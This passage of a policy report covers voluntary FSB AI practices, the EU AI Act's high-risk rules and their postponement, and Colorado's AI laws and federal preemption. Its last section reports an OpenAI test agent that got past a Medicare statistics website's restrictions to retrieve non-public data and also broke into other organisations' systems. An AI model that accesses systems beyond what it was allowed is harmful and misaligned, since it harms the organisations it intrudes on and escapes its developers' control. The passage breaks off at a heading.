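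Voluntary practices can have some force. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advised firms to compare their practices with the FSB's draft and keep a central inventory of their AI. A supervisor can ask a bank why it has no inventory, and the bank will find it awkward to answer that the FSB only recommended one.

The case for binding rules is strongest where a firm would pay for a precaution but others would get most of the benefit. A bank that keeps a second AI supplier ready bears the full cost, while the whole market gains if that bank can keep making payments during an outage. Its competitors can save the money and hope that another bank keeps a backup. North America's grid reliability standards were still voluntary during the 2003 blackout, when FirstEnergy's violations of them harmed customers far outside its own area.

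Under the twelve practices, each firm also manages its own risks, which does little to reduce dependence on a common supplier. A bank could follow all of them and still choose the same model as every other bank. General advice seems adequate for board oversight of AI, where firms differ and knowledge is changing quickly. It is inadequate for supplier registers, incident reports and joint tests, because a supervisor who receives this information from only half the banks cannot tell what the other half depend on. DORA already requires registers and incident reports in the EU, but a bank elsewhere that follows only the FSB's advice may have no duty to provide either.

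## The European Union's rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers almost all industries, unlike DORA, which governs only one. It regulates AI according to its use. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, leaves most AI nearly unregulated, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

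### Two routes to high-risk status

The first way an AI system can count as high-risk is under the EU's product-safety laws, which cover goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices. It is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside organisation to assess the product before sale. These organisations, called notified bodies, are mostly private companies that a member state has authorised. A program that looks for tumours in scans normally needs a notified body's assessment as a medical device, so it is also high-risk under the AI Act.

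The second route to high-risk status is the Act's list of particular uses in eight areas. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* gives the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. In finance, the Act lists programs that judge a person's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, but not programs that trade shares. A modern version of Knight Capital's router would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

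The provider's stated purpose for a system usually determines whether the system is on the list. For products, the consequences of a failure matter too. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of a program that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The program's maker may describe it as an energy saver, but a fault could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning.

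| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency program in a gas appliance | Yes | A failure could kill |
| Most smart-home devices | No | A failure causes discomfort or higher bills |
| Pressure monitor in a water network | Yes | It protects the network and the people who use it |
| Security software in the same control room | No | The Act leaves out components used only for cybersecurity |
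| Program that ranks job applicants | Yes | Employment is on the list |

The fourth row comes from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law. DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, reproduces the recital. A program like CrowdStrike's Falcon, if built on AI, would therefore not be a safety component, even if many control rooms depended on it.

A system with a listed use can still escape the duties if it poses no significant risk. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists four grounds for this. The system may:

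- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve work that a person has already finished;
- look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement;
- prepare material for someone else's assessment.

A program that converts job applications to a standard format could qualify for an exemption on the first ground, but one that profiles applicants could not, because the Act excludes all profiling of individuals from these exemptions. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but it must record its reasons and register the system, and an authority can ask to see the assessment.

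Adding a human reviewer to a high-risk system or splitting it into parts does not remove it from the high-risk category. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines treat linked programs, including AI agents, as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

Aircraft and cars are high-risk products in principle, but most of the Act does not apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for each industry. Driverless taxis in Europe would therefore fall mainly under vehicle law, and AI in aircraft under EASA's specifications.

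### A pressure monitor in a water network

Suppose a software company develops a program that detects bursts in water pipes, using a model trained on pressure readings from several cities. The program warns the control room of a burst and closes a valve if nobody responds within two minutes. The recital that excludes security software lists water pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. From December 2027, the company would have to meet the following duties before it first sold the program.

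The company would start with risk management: identifying how the program could foreseeably cause harm, reducing those risks and testing the result against limits set in advance. If the program missed a burst, dirty water could enter the pipes, and if it detected one falsely, it could close the valve that supplies a hospital. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit. Levy and Perl wanted to fill this gap with a maximum failure rate. The company also judges for itself how serious each failure would be, as Boeing did with MCAS.

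The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. They must also suit the place where customers will use the program. For example, readings from new plastic pipes in a flat city may not suit a program used in a hilly city with nineteenth-century iron pipes.

The company must write a technical file and keep it for ten years. The program must log events automatically, and the company and the utility must keep any logs they control for at least six months. After an accident, investigators could then check whether the program had warned anyone before it closed the valve.

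The Act makes human oversight partly a matter of design, so the program must let operators understand its limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, overrule it and stop it. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which FirstEnergy's operators showed in 2003. Operators can also learn to trust a machine too little. Suppose the network has 1,000 sensors that each send a reading every minute, and the model wrongly reports a burst once in 100,000 readings. At 1.44 million readings a day, it would give about 14 false warnings daily. In a month with one real burst, the operators would see about 430 false warnings and one true one, and they would soon start to ignore them. Because the program closes a valve when nobody responds, each ignored false warning could cut off a street's water.

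A high-risk AI program must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. Robustness can include a backup for when the program fails. Security includes protection against people who feed it false readings or tamper with its training data.

### Who assesses the monitor

The company then has to show that the program meets these requirements, but it does not need anyone else's approval. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that biometric systems are the only listed use that can require a notified body. For the water monitor, the company checks its own work, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. It can do this even though the system could contaminate a city's water, whereas a program that reads scans needs an outside assessment.

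The Act allows self-certification for water-network software partly because it borrowed its structure from product law, where notified bodies had experience with medical devices but not with this kind of software. Self-certification also avoids a queue for outside assessment, but Knight Capital's signed certificate shows that a declaration provides little assurance when the firm misunderstands its own system.

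The company has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the company planned and documented in its first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's change control plan, except that no regulator reviews the water monitor's plan beforehand.

Providers next register most listed systems in an EU database, but they register infrastructure systems with national authorities. After the sale, the company must follow a plan for collecting evidence of how the monitor performs, and it must correct any problems. This evidence is the company's main chance to discover whether the model has become less accurate as a city replaced its pipes.

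### Incident deadlines

A serious incident is one in which a high-risk system directly or indirectly causes one of four kinds of harm, set out in draft guidance by the European Commission (2025). The provider must report it as soon as it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The longest it may wait depends on the harm:

| Harm | Latest report after learning of the incident |
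|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several countries (*Article 73 reporting of serious incidents*). If the water monitor missed a burst and 30 people went to hospital, the company would have up to 15 days to report the incident, or up to ten if one of them died.

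The two-day limit may seldom apply to water and power networks, even though it seems designed for them, because engineers can usually reverse the disruption. Under the draft guidance, most infrastructure incidents would also be reported under other laws. *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that sectors with equivalent reporting rules would report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. It gives the example of critical infrastructure covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services.

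NIS2 is faster, requiring a first warning within 24 hours, but it normally makes the utility responsible for reporting. A utility knows that its own water supply failed, while the software company can see whether its other customers had the same failure. If only the utilities report, the authorities have to discover the common cause themselves.

### The utility's duties and the supervisors

The utility, as the deployer, has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign trained people with the power to intervene, and ensure that any data it supplies suit the program's purpose. If the utility suspects that the monitor is dangerous, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, but the Act exempts infrastructure systems.

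A utility can become a provider without writing any software. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an organisation takes on the provider's duties if it uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one. An engineer could make the utility a provider by connecting a chatbot to the pressure sensors and letting it decide when to close valves. The utility would then need a technical file for a model it did not help train.

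National market surveillance authorities check compliance and can demand documents, order corrections and take a system off the market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises many systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. This arrangement excludes infrastructure systems, so national authorities supervise a water-monitoring system even if one company built both the system and its model.

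The maximum fine for breaking most of these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, and since July 2026 for somewhat larger ones, the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €20 million would therefore pay at most €600,000, which is probably much less than the harm a contaminated water supply would cause.

### Faults shared by many systems

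The Act can address a fault in one widely sold product. If 40 cities buy the same monitor, its maker must assess and test the design before the first sale, and a correction or withdrawal can cover every copy. This helps guard against common-mode failure, but it depends on the maker's own assessment.

The Act does not clearly require the risk assessment to consider what happens if all the copies fail together. A company might conclude that if a burst pipe left one city without water for a day, tankers could supply it, but there would not be enough tankers if 40 cities lost water at once. A company can consider this, but the Act has no explicit rule that the permitted risk must fall as the company's number of customers grows.

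A fault in a model that several companies use is harder to detect. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the system's provider, which helps each provider examine its own product. But if 12 companies build infrastructure software on the same model, each will write a separate risk assessment, and none has to name the model when it registers its system. Under DORA, by contrast, supervisors can look for a common supplier in the banks' registers.

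Incident reports can fill some of this gap, since national authorities must pass them on to the Commission. An official there might notice that failures in two countries involved the same model, but only after the first harm and only if the reports identified the model. Separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models address some dangers in the models themselves.

Part of Kolt's complaint about providers who exclude high-risk uses in their instructions also still applies under the amended law. If a customer turns a general system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally share documents, known limitations and ways the system can fail. But the provider does not have to share this information if it had clearly ruled out such a change. The customer is then responsible for all the duties and may lack the information to meet them.

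AI systems that are safe separately can still cause harm together. The guidelines treat programs that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, which would include a team of AI agents running a water plant. They do not treat 20 banks' investment models or competing taxi companies' routing software this way, because these have no shared purpose. Supervisors who want to test such systems together need industry-specific rules.

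### Why the EU postponed the duties

In the amending law's recitals, the European Union gives two main reasons for delaying the duties. Technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems were all late, and the EU feared that companies would face much higher costs if the duties began anyway. It described the burden of compliance as already "heavier than expected".

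Standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. A standard for the water monitor might specify how to choose test data or measure false warnings. Without one, the company must decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and the authority may disagree.

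On 22 May 2023, the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. According to Data Protection Report, three standards, covering risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, had reached a public draft by May 2026, and the organisations were still preparing most of the others. Companies required to comply that August would have had to guess at much of the standards' content.

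Authorities were late too. National Law Review reports that member states struggled to appoint enforcers. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It published drafts on 19 May and took comments until 23 June, less than six weeks before the duties were originally due to begin.

The postponement gives listed uses another 16 months and products another 12. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to explain how the Act fits with product laws, and until 2 September 2027 to issue a template for monitoring after sale. Companies that wait for the template may have as little as three months to use it before the duties for listed uses begin.

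Who writes the standards is also in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, complained that the Commission was not ensuring that the process was transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in response (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The Commission reviews each standard before listing it, much as FERC does with NERC's standards for American power grids. That review matters a great deal when companies assess themselves, because a weak product that met a weak standard would be presumed lawful.

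### What else the amending law changed

The amending law did more than move dates. The changes with the most bearing on large-scale failures are these:

- It narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.
- It moved machinery to the group of products that the Act mostly leaves to other laws. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.
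- It told the Commission to remove duplicate duties where a product law already gives equal protection, as the law on medical devices might.
- It extended simplified technical documents, which small companies could already use, to somewhat larger firms. It also opened simpler quality management, previously reserved for the very smallest companies, to many small and medium-sized ones.

The exception in the first item is important for infrastructure. Kolt's imagined program, which saved energy by cutting power to water treatment plants, was meant only to improve efficiency. The first half of the new rule would exempt it, but the second half should remove that exemption because the program's failure would endanger people's health. The provider still has to recognise that danger when it classifies its own system.

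To prevent a shortage of assessors for medical devices, the law allows notified bodies that already examine devices to check the AI requirements too, if they have shown the necessary competence. They must apply for full designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A maker of scan-reading software could then deal with one organisation for both the device and AI requirements. The law also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

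### Estimates of the cost

The best-known estimates of compliance costs date from 2021 and concern the draft Act. The Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verifying compliance to cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. Deployers would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The figures drew on a study led by CEPS, a Brussels research institute, which estimated how long each task would take and what the labour would cost.

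That study also estimated that a new quality management system, the company-wide procedures behind a product, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company pays the set-up cost once, whatever it sells. At the lower figure, a company with 100 customers would pay €1,930 per customer, but a start-up with one customer would pay more than its €170,000 product was worth. Such costs favour large providers that sell many copies of one program, which could increase the reliance on shared software that makes common-mode failures so harmful.

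Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank often critical of technology regulation, reached a much higher total the same year. He calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. A small company with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, close to the top of the CEPS range for setting up a new quality management system and maintaining it for a year.

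Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung of CEPS replied that Mueller had misused their study. Its estimate that compliance could add 17% to the cost of a system was an upper limit for companies that did none of the required work already, and it applied only to high-risk systems. Many companies already test their software and keep records, particularly makers of medical devices, who must have a quality management system.

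The CEPS objection is convincing about the total, since most AI is not high-risk. Mueller's figure for a small company with no existing procedures is more plausible. The amending law allows many small companies to use simpler quality management, which should lower that figure, but nobody can yet measure by how much because the duties have not begun. The European Union found the burden heavier than expected but gives no figure for it.

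### What the delay spared and what it left uncovered

The case for the delay is strongest for medical devices. A company cannot sell scan-reading software without certification from a notified body, so a shortage of qualified assessors could have kept a useful program out of hospitals. Patients lose relatively little from a year's delay because existing device law still requires evidence of safety and performance.

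Companies with listed uses could have assessed themselves in August 2026, but might have had to repeat much of the work when the standards arrived. A small company could have spent its first year's profit on a technical file with the wrong contents. But the recitals name no product that the original date would have kept off the market, so the benefit of postponing it is plausible but unmeasured.

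The case against the delay is strongest for AI uses that have no product law of their own. The NIS2 Directive requires a water utility to manage its cybersecurity and report incidents, but neither the utility nor its supplier has to show that an AI monitor can recognise a burst pipe. Discrimination and data protection laws protect job applicants and borrowers, but they do not require an employer or bank to test a system's accuracy as the AI Act will.

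Some of these systems will remain uncovered long after December 2027, because the Act does not apply to a high-risk system first sold before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly. Under the amending law, this exemption covers the whole model line. If the software company sells one water monitor on 1 December 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the duties, while a competitor whose first sale comes a day later must comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may cover some city waterworks but probably not private ones.

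This exemption spares utilities from replacing equipment that works. It also gives companies a reason to release a product before the deadline and then avoid changing its design. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment. An exempt system never had such an assessment, so its maker cannot easily tell which improvements would end the exemption. A cautious maker might delay retraining a model that had begun to miss bursts.

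The EU could have delayed fewer of its rules for high-risk AI. A company needs a technical standard to know how accurate its system must be, but it can register the system, keep logs and report a death without one. The article on incident reports took effect in August 2026, but it applies to almost nothing until the rules that define a high-risk system start in December 2027. If the EU had let those definitions and a few basic duties begin on time, authorities would have had 16 months of incident reports by December 2027, showing which systems fail and how often.

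## Colorado's AI law and the dispute over who may regulate

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024 but never enforced it. After a delay and a lawsuit that the federal government joined, the state approved a narrower law on 14 May 2026. Meanwhile, federal officials were trying to limit what any state may require of AI companies, which raises the question of whether states or Congress should make rules like Colorado's.

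### The 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about Colorado residents. These were decisions about education, jobs, financial services, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services.

The law was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. A program can discriminate even without data on the trait. For instance, if it gives higher scores to applicants with an unbroken work history, it may rank mothers lower without any information about sex or children.

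Developers (Colorado's term for providers) and deployers both had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. For a hiring program, the main duties would have worked as follows:

1. The developer gave each employer documents on the training data, the program's known limits and how it had tested for discrimination.
2. The employer set up a risk-management programme and completed an impact assessment. It repeated the assessment every year and after any substantial modification.
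3. The employer told applicants about the program before making a decision. It gave rejected applicants the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.
4. If either company discovered that the program had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. The developer also had to warn all its known customers.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Small developers had no such exemption. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

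The act addressed harms repeated across many individuals, not sudden disasters. It would not have covered Knight Capital's order router or a program that monitors water pressure, because neither decides whether a person gets a job or a loan.

Repeated harms can still add up when many companies use the same program. Suppose 500 employers use one hiring program, each has 400 applicants over age 50 each year, and a flaw makes the program wrongly reject 1% of them. The program would wrongly reject 2,000 people a year, but few employers would notice because each would account for only four. The developer's duty to warn other customers suited this kind of failure, in which one flaw affects many companies. Once one employer had credibly reported the flaw, the developer would have had 90 days to tell the other 499.

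### The delay and the lawsuit

Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Lawmakers could not agree on the changes, and in August 2025 they postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the state's AI act. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued that the act violated free speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague and denied equal protection of the law. The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. It objected that the act made companies prevent even unintentional differences between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

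The objection about diversity had a basis in the act's text, which exempted systems used only to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity. The objection about unintentional differences looks weaker, since the act covered only "unlawful" differences and so largely required companies to look for discrimination that other laws already prohibited. On free speech, xAI called the act an attempt to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems (Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026)). This complaint applies better to a chatbot that answers political questions than to a program that scores loan applications, but the high-risk rules did not cover chatbots that had no part in consequential decisions.

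Colorado replaced the law before any court had settled these arguments. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Lawmakers introduced a replacement on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. A bipartisan committee had recommended the changes amid concern about overregulation, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

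The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months after the original law's start date. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the original law in the summer of 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*). In May, xAI's case was still pending and could have delayed the replacement too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

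### The two laws compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. It keeps most of the kinds of decision covered before but drops legal services.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
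| Developer's documents | Uses, training data, limits and tests for discrimination | Uses, training data, limits and instructions |
| Risk programme and yearly assessment | Required of most deployers | Not required |
| Discovered discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days; developers also warn customers | No report, but developers tell customers about important updates and changed limits |
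| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution and the data used | The system's role, within 30 days, and details of the data on request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if "commercially reasonable" |
| Correcting violations | A defence for companies that find and fix their own and follow a recognised risk framework | Usually 60 days to fix them after a warning, until 2030 |

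The main protection the new law removes is the duty to look for discrimination before anyone complains. Each of the 2,000 rejected applicants could receive an accurate letter about the program's role, but none would learn about the others. A pattern of discrimination appears only when someone compares groups of applicants, and the 2024 act's yearly review would have encouraged employers to do that. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

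The new law no longer requires the risk programme, the assessments or the reports to the attorney general. The old law had limited the burden by letting one assessment cover several comparable systems and by accepting a similar assessment made for another law. Health care providers gain more than most because the new law exempts much of their work, though not employment decisions.

The replacement is stronger in that it defines meaningful human review. The reviewer must have training, examine the available evidence, have authority to change the decision, and not simply accept the program's output. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 had the authority to act but did not meet many of the other requirements. However, a company with thousands of rejected applicants may be able to use the words "commercially reasonable" to refuse many reviews.

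When someone sues under existing discrimination law, the new law also makes developers and deployers each responsible for damages in proportion to their fault. A contract requiring the deployer to cover the developer's share would generally be void. This gives developers a reason to test their products, but only if victims discover the discrimination and sue.

Colorado set aside $46,190 for the law in its first budget year, assuming the attorney general's department would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That leaves the department little capacity to look for unreported violations.

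### Federal attempts to displace state rules

Congress has not passed a statute that preempts state AI laws in general. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration then tried to restrict those laws by other means.

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, but the task force can still ask courts to invalidate them. The department's intervention in Colorado appears to have been the federal government's first such attempt under the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to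 Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their products. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). Such a statute would also affect Republican states. The law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat said it could "knock out parts of Texas's AI code" (Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026)).

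The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal rules would implicitly displace a law like Colorado's 2024 act wherever the two conflicted. Colorado had approved the act's replacement seven weeks before the vote. EPIC replied that the FTC cannot preempt state law, and a policy statement would not settle the matter, because courts decide whether an agency has read the law correctly. According to Broadband Breakfast, it was still unclear in late November whether the FTC's theory or the task force would lead to a court ruling before Congress acted.

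A June 2026 House draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, while letting them regulate its use (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). The two are hard to separate for an AI application. If a state lets employers use only hiring programs that have passed a test for age bias, the rule formally regulates use, but developers will have to build their programs to pass the test.

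### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A broad ban on state AI laws therefore has little chance of passing in the Congress that meets in January 2027. Representative Lori Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on developers of the most powerful models, so that it would override only weaker state laws.

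Lawyers call this "floor preemption". If federal law required companies to report an incident within 15 days, a state could still require a report within five. A state rule that required reports within five days but only for deaths would be harder to compare, and someone would have to decide whether it was more protective.

Democrats cannot easily pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than Democrats have. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. State laws will probably remain the main general rules on AI in the United States for some time. Democrats gained six governorships and will hold 30.

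### The $600 billion estimate

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, expects from faster AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The total therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption and how much that adoption would add to the economy. If the other $39 billion stays fixed, the estimate changes as follows:

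| Share of the expected extra tax revenue that appears | Total saving |
|---|---|
| All | $600 billion |
| Half | $320 billion |
| One tenth | $95 billion |
| None | $39 billion |

If federal taxes take about 17% of national income, the full figure of $561 billion in tax requires about $3.3 trillion in extra income. Over ten years, that is roughly 1% of the present American economy each year. State laws might cost that much if they kept many firms from using AI, but the Census figures show adoption still rising in 2026 while states continued to pass such laws. This evidence is weak too, because adoption might have risen faster without the laws and Colorado's original act was never enforced, but it is a reason to seek an independent estimate before relying on CCIA's.

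Savings for the federal budget also differ from benefits to the public. When a biased program keeps a family from renting an apartment, the family's loss barely affects federal revenue.

### Conflicting rules or an absent Congress

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a 1 December debate between the two sides. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned that some state laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. These requirements would conflict if a company could not obey both. But his example concerns online safety, and most differences between state AI laws are probably less severe. For example, a hiring-software company can usually comply with two states' notice rules by following the stricter one.

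Differences between state laws still cost companies money, particularly small ones that need a lawyer to compare the rules. As of March 2026, only Colorado, California, Utah and Texas had passed laws setting some AI rules across the private sector, although the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, spoke of a patchwork of 50 state regimes. Connecticut followed in May. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, so companies have to follow far fewer rules than the number of bills suggests.

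Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said states had acted because Congress had not. He would have the states regulate fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and the federal government regulate catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This division suits large-scale failures reasonably well, since a fault in shared software can affect people in many states. But a state law can also protect people elsewhere, because a developer that corrects a program for Colorado will often correct it for every customer. xAI cited this effect outside Colorado as a reason to strike the law down.

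Butler proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. This would address much of Schruers' complaint, but Congress would need to know which protections work. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can supply evidence of this. Colorado's 2024 act could have shown how often companies found discrimination and how much the assessments cost them, but the state replaced it before collecting a year of results.

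## AI agents that act in other organisations' computer systems

Colorado's law applies to decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so a company can usually tell in advance whether the law covers a program. It is harder to tell with an AI agent built on a general-purpose model. The same agent may compare suppliers and book travel, and it does much of its work in other organisations' software. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent with an ordinary research task broke into an Australian government website, and rules written for particular uses offered little protection.

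### The Medicare statistics website

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, had a website where researchers could look up medical statistics. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then turned to the Medicare website, got past its restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives this account, drawing on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

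OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Services Australia rated the impact as low, but this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

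In July, some of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then began reviewing its agents' past behaviour and found the Medicare intrusion, which its security team had recorded by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

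About 12 weeks passed between the intrusion and the email, roughly eight before OpenAI recorded the incident and four after. The weakness was still there in September, so anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to know more of the facts before it contacted those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five Australian government websites. It had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which agents did things nobody had intended.

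### A test without a deployer

OpenAI was testing the agent, although early reports that it was "conducting research" could suggest that a customer was using it. Information Age describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) calls the model unreleased and reports OpenAI's statement that the breaches occurred during its evaluation.

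A model in testing has a developer but no deployer, so duties on hospitals, banks or employers that use AI could not apply. Other laws did not clearly require OpenAI to tell anyone either:

- Australia had no general duty to report AI incidents. Its data-breach law concerns personal information, and nobody had found evidence that the agent reached any.
- California's law on developers of the most powerful models was in force and does not depend on a model being on sale. But it makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.
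- The EU's AI Act exempts testing before release, except in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether giving an agent access to the live internet during a test removes the exemption.

In October, the Australian government was still considering whether the intrusion had broken the law. In Australia, unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence only if a person intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. A prosecutor would struggle to prove this if nobody at OpenAI had wanted the agent to enter the website. Kwon described OpenAI's disclosures as "voluntary actions" for which the company had been trying to devise a standard (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

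### When the reporting deadlines would have begun

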